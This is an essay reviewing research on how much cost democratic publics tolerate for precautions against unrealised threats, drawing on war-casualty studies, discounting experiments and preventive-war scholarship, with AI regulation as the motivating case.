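# How far democracies will bear costs for threats that have not yet appeared, and what this means for AI precaution

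## What is cost tolerance, and why might it fail for a threat no one can see yet?

Governments often ask citizens to bear costs now for protection against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. They raise armies before an attack, build levees before a flood and restrict technologies before an accident. In a democracy, the citizens who bear these costs can also vote the government out. Political scientists, economists and historians have therefore long asked how much a democratic public will sacrifice, and whether it will sacrifice less when the danger is only a forecast. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where proposals to license developers or limit their computing power would impose costs today to prevent disasters that have no precedent.

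Cost tolerance is how much loss a public will accept from a policy before support falls below what the policy needs to continue. Policies need different levels of support, so the same public can tolerate much more loss from one than from another. A war that depends on annual funding from the legislature can end soon after a majority turns against it, while an existing law may survive for years with little support.

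An unrealised threat is a danger whose harm has not yet happened, so people must infer its size and likelihood. They must infer more about some threats than others. Residents of a town that has never flooded can study records from towns that have, but nobody has records of a nuclear war between great powers.

A precaution can cost lives, money or benefits that people would otherwise have enjoyed. The French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville gave an example of each in *Democracy in America*, written in the 1830s. He thought one could not learn what a democracy was able to sacrifice until Americans gave half their income to the government, as the English had done, or sent a twentieth of their population into battle, as France had. His example of a forgone benefit was tea, which Americans gave up for a time at the start of the War of Independence.

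People who give up tea know what they are missing, but the benefits they lose when a new technology is regulated are harder to notice. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley count consumer goods and cures for diseases that people would never get among the burdens of very cautious regulation. The company that hoped to sell a drug has reason to blame the regulator, but a patient who dies because nobody developed it does not.

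### Too late, or too much

Tocqueville thought that democracies did worst in foreign affairs. A democratic people could make "an occasional effort of remarkable vigor", but it would not persevere for long or wait patiently for results. He reasoned that enthusiasm leads people to face danger, but they keep facing it only if they clearly see what the sacrifice is for. He believed that democratic publics usually lacked this foresight, and that the poor would feel a war tax far more sharply than the rich. Democracies were good at repairing their mistakes, but he warned that "a democracy can only obtain truth as the result of experience" and that some nations might perish before they learned.

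That last claim, about learning only from experience, is the worrying one for an unrealised threat, because nobody has the experience yet. Tocqueville had little evidence for any of this, as he partly admitted, because the United States had fought only one war for its existence. An editor's note in the English translation adds that the Civil War, which began after his death, showed Americans capable of enormous sacrifices in money and men. This is a good answer to his doubts about endurance, but it does not address his claim about learning only from experience, since the danger was already visible by then.

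George Kennan, the American diplomat who framed the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, repeated the charge in his book *American Diplomacy* (1951). According to The American Conservative, he blamed the failures of US foreign policy on lawmakers' deference to popular opinion, which he called "diplomacy by dilettantism". The historian Jeremi Suri, in *George Kennan*, quotes his best-known image, which compares democracy to a prehistoric monster with a brain the size of a pin. The monster lies in the mud and ignores its surroundings until someone practically whacks its tail off, then fights so blindly that it "largely wrecks his native habitat".

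So Kennan feared excess as well as delay. Tocqueville did too. He thought popular sympathy for revolutionary France would have drawn the United States into war with England if Washington had not resisted it.

The main modern evidence that democracies overspend on threats comes from counter-terrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2011) report in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that the United States increased its domestic security spending by over a trillion dollars, including opportunity costs, in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They blame "probability neglect", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for people's tendency to focus on how bad a frightening outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Because this spending followed a visible catastrophe, it supports Kennan's picture of democracy as a monster that overreacts once roused, but it is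 weak evidence that a democracy would overspend on a danger that had never struck.

### When a precaution pays

Both worries assume some right amount to spend. The simplest test is that a precaution pays if the cut in the probability of the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost:

cut in probability × harm > cost

Mueller and Stewart calculate the first term by multiplying the probability of a successful attack without the new measures by the share of that risk the measures remove. If the harm includes deaths, the test also requires a money value for them. Economists usually derive this value from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a stated benefit such as a small cut in the risk of dying.

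Suppose that a disaster would do $50 billion of harm, and that a programme costing $200 million a year would halve its yearly chance.

| Yearly chance without the programme | Cut in the chance (percentage points) | Expected harm averted per year | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | $250 million | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | 0.25 | $125 million | No |
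| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | $25 million | No |

The programme breaks even if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 125. Two people who agree about the harm, the cost and the programme's effectiveness will still disagree about whether to fund it if one believes the chance is 1 in 100 and the other believes it is 1 in 200. Waiting will not settle the matter soon, because both should expect the next fifty years to pass without the disaster. The probability of that is about 61% if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and about 78% if it is 1 in 200.

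Mueller and Stewart's figures depend on the same unknown. They take $75 billion a year in extra government spending and assume, generously in their view, that it removes 45% of the risk. For the spending to break even, the country would otherwise have to face 1,667 attacks a year of the size attempted in Times Square in 2010 ($100 million of damage each), or nearly one a year the size of September 2001. A nuclear explosion in Manhattan, at $5 trillion, would justify the spending if it would otherwise happen once in thirty years. Decades of data make the answer fairly clear for small bombs, but there are no data for a nuclear one. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism in particular.

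Shulman and Thornley, who apply the test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, accept that catastrophes this large have no past frequency, so they rely on near misses, statistical models, technological trends and other people's published estimates. They add that these estimates can be rough, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This is fair when the harm is enormous, because the break-even probability is then tiny. But how much a programme would cut the risk is also a matter of judgement, and a sceptic can dispute it just as easily.

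The test also simplifies by treating a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss as equally bad. People who buy insurance prefer the certain loss, so they might reasonably pay for some of the precautions that fail the test in the table.

### Why people may refuse a precaution that pays

One explanation is that people may discount future benefits, valuing them less the later they come. Researchers test for this with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, ran one with 2,405 people in the United Kingdom, who each made eight choices between two imaginary life-saving policies. The policies cost between £10 million and £500 million and saved between 500 and 100,000 lives, and in one version of the survey the wait for results could be as long as a century.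 Because the features were combined at random, policies with long waits were no more likely than others to be expensive or to save few lives, so Barnfield could measure the effect of the wait by itself.

People preferred earlier results. Respondents aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off after 50 years than one that paid off within 10, and 32 points less likely if the wait was 100 years. But support did not drop sharply at the point where respondents could expect to be dead, which is evidence against plain selfishness, and parents answered much as non-parents did. Respondents also much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. Impatience on this scale would not prevent support for a precaution with a big enough payoff. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the survey gave the number of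 lives each policy could be expected to save, which nobody can supply for a threat that has not yet appeared.

Some apparent impatience is probably disbelief. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future*, found experimentally that people valued policy benefits less when they were delayed, and traced much of the effect to uncertainty about the long term. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* gives a reason for caution about older results, because standard survey questions tend to mix up dislike of waiting with dislike of risk. The distinction matters because better evidence about a threat could win over people who doubt it, but not those who simply want their benefits soon.

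Voters are sometimes right to doubt that a threat is real. According to Mueller and Stewart, US intelligence estimated after September 2001 that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, but by 2005 investigators had found no true sleeper cells. A voter who discounted the official warnings would have been closer to the truth than the officials were.

A voter may also believe in the danger but doubt the government. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) argue in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that citizens pay first and must trust officials to deliver later. Those officials may pursue their own aims, or a future government may drop the promise for convenience. Support for paying therefore depends on the institutions that will carry out the policy. If so, a public that rejects a safety levy may be judging the agency that would spend it, and might accept the same levy under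 an agency it trusted more.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward relief spending (money paid out after a disaster) but not prevention spending (money paid beforehand to make disasters rarer or milder). One possible explanation it lists is that when prevention works, nobody can see what would have happened without it. A family knows roughly what a relief cheque is worth, but if its house doesn't flood, it can't tell whether the new drainage or the weather kept the house dry. News coverage probably widens the gap, since rescues make better news stories than drainage work.

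Not knowing what would have happened without a precaution can also protect people who overspend on it. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows, who pointed out that a politician who backs lavish counter-terrorism can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can claim that the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A quiet year may look like evidence that the precaution was unnecessary if the disaster has never happened, but like success if it has.

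The leader who takes a precaution may also not be the one who benefits from it. The flood that tests a levee may come years after its builder has left office, so the builder takes the blame for the taxes and a successor gets the credit. Healy and Malhotra include this explanation too, but their study mainly documents how voters behave and does not establish which of these explanations accounts for that behavior.

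### Three limits that look alike

A precaution can fail at any of three limits: what the public would accept, what leaders believe it would accept, and what institutions and organised interests allow. Tocqueville once asked an acquaintance in Philadelphia why legislators did not tax brandy if drink caused so much crime. The man replied that they had often thought of it, but there might be a revolt, and members who voted for the tax would be sure to lose their seats. Tocqueville concluded that drinkers must be the majority. He may have been right, but he had learned only how legislators expected the public to react.

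Most writers take the limit to be what the public would accept. Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it, because it would lose the support of most citizens. They apply the term to policies that demand heavy sacrifices for future generations. They predict this loss of support from most people's limited concern for those generations, but do not measure the point at which most citizens would withdraw their support.

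But leaders act on what they believe about voters. Kennan complained about "what passes for our public opinion in the thinking of official Washington". Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada and asked them to choose between two plans for a crumbling bridge. They could choose a quick repair that would last ten years, or a new bridge that would last at least sixty but disrupt traffic for five. Asked about voters in general, 48% of the politicians placed them towards the short-term end of a scale and 35% towards the long-term end. Those who thought voters cared about the long term were significantly more willing to build the new bridge. The time left until a politician's next election made no detectable difference.

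This suggests that beliefs about voters can restrain a leader even when no election is near. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and far-sighted politicians may assume that voters resemble them. The bridge was also visibly falling apart, which makes it an easier case than a threat that has not yet appeared. Mueller and Stewart suspect a similar misjudgement in national politics. Ronald Reagan responded to the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon with a few speeches and an eventual withdrawal. Whatever pressure he faced to do more, voters re-elected him the next year.

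Institutions and organised interests can stop a policy that both voters and leaders would support. In *Future Publics*, MacKenzie (2013) lists voters' immediate concerns as one of the usual explanations for democratic short-sightedness, alongside short electoral cycles, powerful groups with short-term interests, and the absence of future people from politics. In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) names three hurdles for policies with immediate costs and later benefits: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting distant effects, and institutional capacity. Only electoral risk is directly about voters, and Jacobs traces even that to their limited attention.

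Different evidence would point to each limit. If the limit is the public's tolerance, support should fall as surveys state higher costs, and governments that impose those costs should lose votes or have to back down. If it is leaders' beliefs, leaders should underestimate public support compared with surveys from the same place, and some should change course when they see the survey results. If it is institutions or organised interests, measures with both public and official support should still fail in committees, courts or negotiations with industry, and countries with similar public opinion but different institutions should end up with different policies.

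The limits also affect one another. An industry that opposes a rule has a strong incentive to tell legislators that voters will hate it, and a legislator who gives in to the industry may prefer to blame the voters. The problem is harder when every legislator expects to lose office over a precaution, because none will propose it and no election will show whether they were right.

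## How many casualties will democratic publics accept in war?

Researchers have studied war more than any other case of a public reacting to a policy's growing burdens. Newspapers report the number of dead and pollsters repeat the same questions for years, so researchers can compare deaths with public support. Most of this work is about casualty sensitivity, or how strongly support for a war falls as a country's own soldiers die.

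### Mueller's curve

The political scientist John Mueller, who later wrote the homeland security study with Stewart, published the classic result in 1971. He collected polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam, most of which asked Americans whether entering the war had been a mistake. Janda, in *Mueller*, a set of teaching notes, reprints his main equations:

Korea: support (%) = 114.46 − 14.89 × log₁₀(casualties)

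Vietnam: support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties)

Casualties here means all Americans killed, wounded or missing up to the date of the poll. Support falls by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grow tenfold.

| Total casualties | Logarithm | Predicted support, Korea | Predicted support, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 70% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 55% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 40% | 43% |

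In the Korean equation, support for the war falls by about 4.5 percentage points when casualties rise from 1,000 to 2,000, but by less than a tenth of a point when they rise from 100,000 to 101,000. Mueller thought that people with serious misgivings turned against a war early, leaving supporters who were much harder to sway.

Support depends heavily on how the question is worded, so this curve does not give a single breaking point. Some of the Korean polls asked instead whether the United States had been right to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion of South Korea". Support was about 15 points higher with this wording, a difference as large as the effect of a tenfold rise in casualties. Predicted support falls to 50% at about 21,000 casualties with the "mistake" question and at about 230,000 with the other, which is more than the United States suffered in the whole war.

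### Was it the casualties?

Support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam mostly declined, so anything that kept growing during the wars would appear to explain the decline, including total casualties and the number of days since the wars began. Mueller knew this, but he preferred casualties because they mounted quickly in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, yet support followed almost the same path in both wars when he plotted it against the logarithm of casualties. The paths were much less alike when he plotted support against time.

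Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), agreed that human costs matter but thought that Mueller's measure left out recent losses. If two wars had each caused 20,000 casualties, but only one had caused 3,000 of them in the last month, the public would probably feel differently about them. They found that recent losses had an important effect on opinion beyond the effect of total losses. Their later work on the same wars, Korea and Vietnam, found that casualties broken down by date and by the soldiers' home towns tracked opinion better than the logged national total did (Gartner and Segura 2021).

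Iraq fits this pattern less well. In *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, Bahador and Walker used more than 400 polls from the first six years of the war and found that total casualties explained the fall in support better than recent casualties did. Althaus et al. (2014) describe recent losses as the more important factor in current scholarship, but the Iraq result suggests that which factor matters more may depend on the war.

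Sidman and Norpoth (2012) make a more radical criticism in *Fighting to win*. They argue that casualties hardly affected public support, and that a few shocks did the damage: China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950, and the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. They added more polls to Mueller's series, used a statistical method that can handle months without polls, and counted only deaths, not wounded or missing.

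In their simplest model of Vietnam, support for the war falls by 9.6 points for each tenfold rise in deaths. The drop is 3.6 points once they account for the Tet Offensive and for the tendency of opinion to resemble the previous month's. They estimate that Tet eventually lowered support by 14 points. Before Tet, opinion had been strikingly steady, with support the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, before the United States intervened on a large scale.

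Their Korean result is much weaker than it looks. After the same adjustments, the estimated effect of deaths is close to zero, but the margin of error is so wide that it includes a fall in support of more than 25 points for each tenfold rise in deaths. It is also hard to treat China's entry as a rival explanation to casualties, since it brought heavy American losses as well as the prospect of a much bigger war. Still, support on their measure fell from 63% to 39% between September and December 1950, a sudden drop that Mueller's kind of curve does not predict.

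### Success, and a good enough reason

If bad news from the battlefield reduces support for a war more than the death toll does, people's willingness to accept deaths should depend on whether they expect to win. In *Success Matters*, Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) argued that this willingness depends on believing that the war is right and that it will succeed. They argued that each belief has a stronger effect when a person also holds the other, and they thought the belief in success was the more important of the two.

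Just before the November 2004 presidential election, when more than 1,100 American troops had died in the Iraq War, Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver asked a national sample how many deaths they would accept (*Iraq the Vote*, 2007). Of those who answered, 23% opposed the war even with no deaths, and another 24% would support it only with no deaths. The other 53% would accept at least 1,500, including 16% who would accept 50,000. Gelpi and his colleagues then used the two beliefs to predict casualty tolerance in a statistical model.

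| View of the Iraq War | Share of respondents | Predicted to accept at least 1,500 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and likely to succeed | 49% | 89% |
| Wrong, but likely to succeed | 15% | 40% |
| Right, but likely to fail | 8% | 34% |
| Wrong, and likely to fail | 29% | 21% |

In these figures, the two beliefs together make a striking difference. The 40% and 34% in the middle rows are too close to show much about which belief matters more, although models that use finer measures of both beliefs give more weight to success. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, in *Paying the Human Costs of War*, extend the argument back to Korea and claim that even small costs will turn the public against a war it expects to lose.

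People who support a war may come to believe it will succeed because they support it. The two opinions were strongly correlated (0.66), and one survey is not enough to establish which came first. If support produces optimism, a president who persuades people that victory is near may gain less than the table implies.

Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler argued over the theory in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006), an exchange of letters in an academic journal. Louis Klarevas pointed out that in June 2006 about 55% of Americans still expected the United States to succeed in Iraq, yet around 60% disapproved of President Bush's handling of the war. By then more than 2,500 American troops had died. He concluded that people still believed in victory but had begun to doubt that it was worth the losses.

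Gelpi and Reifler replied that people can disapprove of the president without wanting to leave Iraq. In one of the June 2006 polls, 50% wanted to keep troops there until the situation was stable and 47% wanted to bring them home as soon as possible. They added that optimism had dropped by about ten points since October 2004, while disapproval had risen by about ten. They also reported that casualties did not affect Bush's approval from the handover of sovereignty to Iraq in 2004 until shortly after Iraq's January 2005 elections, but began to hurt it again that spring as the war went badly.

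I agree with Gelpi and Reifler about which poll to use to measure the public's tolerance for casualties, since a war can continue under an unpopular president.

 

But as Klarevas pointed out, someone can expect to win a war and still think it a waste of lives. In his view, Americans consider what a war is for as well as how many Americans die in it. They would not accept more than a few dozen deaths for nation-building in Somalia, but they accepted hundreds of thousands in the Second World War.

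Bruce Jentleson had already made a version of this argument in 1992. He found that Americans were more willing to support force to restrain an aggressor than to remake another country's government. The Korean polls fit this well, since the wording that produced higher support mentioned stopping an invasion (though it also dropped the word "mistake"). So does a poll from early 1944 that Mueller (2000) cites, in which only 20% of Americans favoured a peace that would have left Hitler with what he then held, which still included France.

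### Following the leaders

Adam Berinsky doubts the assumption behind all these explanations, that people weigh up a war for themselves. In *Assuming the costs of war* (2007), he used surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq War and found little sign that citizens made complex calculations of costs and benefits. He argued that they relied on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders and other prominent figures about what to think. Most of the public goes along with leaders when they agree on a war, but opinion divides when leaders do.

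This would explain why people can have firm views about a war and only a vague idea of its death toll. Sidman and Norpoth cite research on Iraq in which Americans' estimates of the number of deaths varied widely, and the accuracy of those estimates was almost unrelated to their opinions of the war. MIT Political Science quotes Berinsky as saying that attacks such as Pearl Harbor affected support for war, but that support mostly followed the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict".

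The Korean War does not fit this theory easily. In 1951 President Truman, a Democrat, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war in order to win it. Sidman and Norpoth found that Democrats in a survey that June sided with MacArthur over Truman by about five to four. About 70% of those who sided with Truman backed the war, compared with 45% of those who sided with MacArthur. Sidman and Norpoth take this as evidence that people wanted victory and turned against a war that did not offer it. Party loyalty clearly did not keep Democrats behind Truman, but MacArthur was one of the most famous men in the country, so some of them may just have been following a different leader.

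Baum and Groeling (2010), in *Reality Asserts Itself*, offer a sensible compromise. Early in a war, the president knows far more than the public and can shape how people see it. This influence shrinks as the war goes on and people learn from events. If Baum and Groeling are right, elite cues should matter most when the public has the least evidence from events.

### The week after a death

Most of the evidence so far compares trends, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of casualties. *Losing on the Home Front?* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2011. The surveys asked whether the United States and NATO should keep troops there until the situation was stable or remove them as soon as possible. The interviews were not scheduled around the fighting, so the paper could compare people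 who answered just after their country had lost soldiers with others in the same country and year.

Each additional soldier killed by hostile action in the seven days before the interview raised support for withdrawal by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 54%. Deaths in the week after the interview, which could not have affected the answers, showed no relationship with support for withdrawal, and this supports the finding. Accidental deaths had no detectable effect. The death of a soldier from another coalition country had about a quarter of the effect, and that estimate is less certain.

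The effect of each death must fade, because if it were permanent, fewer than sixty deaths would have turned everyone in favour of withdrawal, and the United States alone lost more than 2,000 soldiers. Fetzer and colleagues found that support for withdrawal rose most sharply in the first week after a death. They also found some evidence that people reacted less after the United States announced a large increase in troops in December 2009. This weaker reaction would fit Mueller's idea that a public hardens to losses, but the design cannot measure how years of casualties affect opinion.

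The study provides more evidence about the role of news coverage. Each hostile death led to more newspaper articles about Afghanistan, but around major sports finals the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Casualties also had no detectable effect on support for withdrawal around these finals. The finals themselves presumably did not change anyone's view of the war, so the likely explanation is that fewer people heard about the deaths. However, only the United States and Britain had surveys that coincided with both deaths and finals, so this result rests on much less evidence than the total of nine countries suggests.

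A survey experiment in 2020 supports the main finding. Fetzer and colleagues told some of 1,029 Americans how many US troops had died in action in Afghanistan. Those people favoured withdrawal more strongly, by 0.13 to 0.20 points on a four-point scale. Figures for allied deaths had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

### Paying for someone else's war

In Ukraine, Western governments have supplied money and weapons while Ukrainians have done the fighting, so Western opinion on the war can show how people weigh costs when their own soldiers are not fighting. *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* (Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Each person saw four pairs of strategies for supporting Ukraine, which varied at random in nine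 ways, and chose one from each pair.

| Feature of the strategy | Range | Change in the chance of being chosen, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian soldiers killed | 12,500 to 50,000 | −8 points |
| Ukrainian civilians killed | 4,000 to 16,000 | −10 points |
| Russian soldiers killed | 25,000 to 100,000 | No significant change |
| Damage to Ukrainian infrastructure | $50 billion to $200 billion | Much smaller than for Ukrainian deaths |
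| Military aid from respondent's country | 0.1% to 0.3% of GDP | −5.1 points, together with economic aid |
| Economic aid from respondent's country | 0.1% to 0.3% of GDP | (included above) |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine | 0% to 10% | −9 points |
| Territory ceded to Russia | None to about 16% of Ukraine | −11 points |
| Ukrainian self-determination | Full, to Russian influence over the government | −11 points |

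People cared a great deal about the political outcome for Ukraine, Ukrainian lives and nuclear risk, and much less about money. Moving from the best political outcome to the worst cut a strategy's chance of being chosen by 22 percentage points, more than four times the effect of the highest aid cost. Rudolph and colleagues calculate that aid would have to reach about 2.6% of GDP, or $703 billion for the United States, to have the same effect as that change in outcome.

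That last figure is a doubtful extrapolation, because the experiment never tested total aid above 0.6% of GDP. The experiment also presented the cost as a percentage of GDP, and respondents might have reacted more strongly to a tax rise or a cut in services. Nor do the results show how many people would support any of these strategies. Respondents had to choose one of two each time, so someone who wanted to send nothing still had to pick the less objectionable plan.

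The five publics had broadly similar preferences, but each was deeply divided. Among the quarter of respondents with the most pro-Western attitudes, giving up territory to the 2023 front line cut a strategy's chance of being chosen by 25 points. The most anti-Western quarter hardly cared how much land Ukraine lost. Rudolph and colleagues compare the pro-Western group with Ukrainians, most of whom, according to earlier surveys, were willing to fight at any cost to keep their full sovereignty. We would expect such willingness among Ukrainians if people accept larger losses when they are the ones under attack.

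### Do democracies lose long wars?

If voters tire of casualties, democracies ought to do badly in long wars. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies usually win, and argued that this is partly because leaders who fear the voters start only wars they expect to win. But they also found that the advantage fades as a war gets longer. Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) examines France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam, and argues that beating an insurgency takes casualties and brutality that the educated middle class at home will not accept.

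Merom's cases are all democracies, so they cannot show whether democracies do worse against insurgents than other governments do. Dictatorships lose such wars too, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. In 2010, Jason Lyall compared democracies with non-democracies that faced similar conditions in insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. He found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

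This is strong evidence against a general democratic weakness in long wars. It is weaker evidence about public tolerance of casualties, because a government that expects voters to object may stay out of a war, which then never appears in the data. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

Wars often continue for years after the public turns against them. Support for the Vietnam War had fallen to 32% by September 1969, but American troops did not leave until 1973. During the war in Afghanistan, an average of 54% of people in the nine countries favoured withdrawal in 2007–2011, but the coalition stayed until 2021. Some members left sooner. The Dutch coalition government collapsed over the war in early 2010, and François Hollande withdrew almost all French troops from operations in Afghanistan soon after winning the presidency on a promise to do so. A war can continue despite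 much more opposition in some political systems than in others.

### When there is no visible enemy

Very little of this evidence concerns a danger that has not yet done harm. The closest example is a 1990s survey in which Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans how many US deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction. They cited the average answer, about 30,000, in a newspaper article as evidence that the public was not afraid of casualties. Klarevas pointed out that the median was 500 and the most common answer was 100. Gelpi and Reifler complained that he had taken the average out of context, but did not dispute the other figures.

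The median is a better guide than the average for a policy that needs majority support, because a few very large answers can pull up the average. The median respondent was willing to accept 500 deaths over a threat that was still only a possibility. That is well below the 1,500 deaths that 53% of respondents would accept in October 2004, but by then the United States had been through the September 2001 attacks and was already at war in Iraq, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

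The Ukraine experiment's results on nuclear risk are more encouraging. A 10% risk of a nuclear strike put people off a policy almost as much as an extra 12,000 civilian deaths. So people can take an unrealised threat seriously, at least when it is familiar and someone tells them the probability. But the threat in that experiment was a reason to avoid a risky policy, and people may not be as willing to make sacrifices for a policy meant to reduce a threat.

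The war research on success is the hardest to apply to precaution. People at home can see when soldiers capture a city or drive back an army. A successful precaution gives its supporters no such visible victories, although it may also spare them visible setbacks like the Tet Offensive. In Afghanistan, combat deaths turned people against the war but accidental deaths did not, perhaps because only combat deaths suggested that the war was going badly, or because the accidents got little coverage. The cost of a precaution might likewise do little damage to support if people do not read it as a sign of failure, but researchers cannot use casualty studies to work out how many dollars or lost products would affect support as much as one death.

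Leaders would probably have more influence over public opinion about an invisible threat than about a war. Baum and Groeling found that a president's early advantage wears off as events give people other information. With a threat that has not appeared, there may be no such events for years. Leaders who agreed could then sustain public support for a long time on very little evidence. If they disagreed, people would have little besides party loyalty to guide them.

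## Do democracies go to war to stop a future danger?

A preventive war is one that a state starts when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming a greater danger later. The public must accept deaths now to avoid a harm that may never come, so preventive war is the closest parallel in military history to a precaution that requires large sacrifices. In a pre-emptive war, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack in June 1967 on Egyptian troops massing in the Sinai.

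Jack Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive war by what the attacker wants. Leaders who pre-empt do not want a war but think they have no choice, while leaders who choose a preventive war want one because they expect to fight on worse terms if they wait. They may try to hide this, as German leaders did in 1914 when they wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger but insisted on letting it mobilise first.

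Politicians also blur pre-emption and prevention. President George W. Bush called his policy towards Iraq pre-emptive, but he made the case for prevention. He argued in June 2002 that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long", and did not argue that Iraq was about to attack.

The same arithmetic applies to preventive war as to any other precaution. Suppose a war now would kill 10,000 people and a war in ten years would kill 30,000. If fighting now would remove the danger completely, it saves lives on average only if the later war would otherwise be more than one-third likely. If fighting now would only halve the chance of the later war, that war would otherwise have to be more than two-thirds likely. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, adds that a state's temptation to attack depends on how fast and how far it expects to fall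 behind. A state that falls behind may also have to make concessions to its rival even if they never fight.

Leaders have to guess at most of these quantities. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. The National Interest's *Preventive Wars* quotes his reason: "one cannot see the cards of Providence far enough ahead".

### Schweller's claim

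The political scientist Randall Schweller claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. He looked at leading states that saw a rival catching up with them. Authoritarian leaders in that position usually preferred to attack. Democracies made concessions, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength.

*Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) sets out Schweller's reasons for expecting democracies to avoid preventive war. Citizens fund wars with their taxes and die in them, and they will be especially unwilling to do so when nobody has attacked them and the only justification is a long-range forecast. A leader who fights anyway will struggle to get credit for preventing a harm that nobody saw. The legislature may share the voters' reluctance and refuse to approve the war. Schweller also thought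 that democratic citizens find it immoral to kill large numbers of people on the mere assumption that their own future safety requires it.

Silverstone concentrates on the moral argument, on the grounds that voters dislike the deaths and expense of every war and only the moral argument explains why they would object to preventive war in particular. But voters also have more reason to object to the deaths and expense of a preventive war. A voter who would accept 1,000 deaths to repel an invasion could reasonably accept far fewer to avoid an invasion that might never come.

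Other writers thought the obstacle was institutional. George Kennan believed that a preventive war would require secret deliberation and quick decisions, which the American system made impossible by dividing power among so many people. If he was right, a democracy might be unable to start such a war even if its voters supported it.

Schweller counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and he argued that democratic opinion and institutions discourage preventive war against strong opponents but not weak ones. He also stated the claim in terms of great powers, from Sparta to Nazi Germany. Few great powers were democracies for most of that period, so we would expect few preventive wars by democracies even if democracy made no difference.

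Levy considers the claim "too strong", but he finds it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars. He suggests another possible reason, which is that leaders who go to war now face the political consequences themselves, when they could wait and leave the danger to a successor. Democratic leaders are also more likely than authoritarian ones to lose power after a defeat.

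Levy also cites psychological research that points the other way. People tend to take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and they discount future losses less than future gains. A leader who thinks the country is losing power might therefore take a gamble that a more secure leader would refuse.

### Israel in 1956 and 1981

In 1955 Egypt arranged to buy a large quantity of weapons from Czechoslovakia. According to Levy, Israeli leaders already believed a second war with their neighbours was inevitable, and their failure to get arms from France or the United States strengthened the case for attacking first. Israel attacked Egyptian forces in the Sinai on 29 October 1956, and the British and French air forces joined in two days later (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*).

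Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign looks like a counterexample to Schweller, though Israel was not a great power and its leaders also had other motives. *The Domestic Sources of Israel's Decision to Launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign* (2015) argues that domestic politics mattered as much as the threat from abroad. On this account, mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, and the prime minister, the ruling party's bosses and the army each saw war as a way to advance their own aims.

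Levy is cautious about the case too. He thinks fear of a rival's growing power may be necessary for a particular war without being enough to cause it, and he gives 1956 as an example. He cannot think of any war that this fear caused by itself. If only such wars counted as preventive, neither democracies nor dictatorships would ever have fought one. Levy therefore calls a war preventive if prevention was its main cause, and people can disagree about whether it was in 1956.

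The Sinai War is better evidence against Kennan's point about secrecy. Israel, Britain and France, all democracies, planned the attack together in secret. Because there was no public debate beforehand, the decision is weak evidence of how many deaths Israelis would have accepted to weaken Egypt.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, which Israel feared would become the centre of a weapons programme. The attack was plainly preventive, since Iraq was still building the reactor, but it was a single air raid and fell far short of Schweller's threshold for a war. Levy's conditions that make such a raid attractive include a good chance of destroying the target, a low risk of retaliation and a long wait before the rival can rebuild. Osirak shows that a democracy will act against a threat that has not yet appeared when it expects to lose very little by doing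 so.

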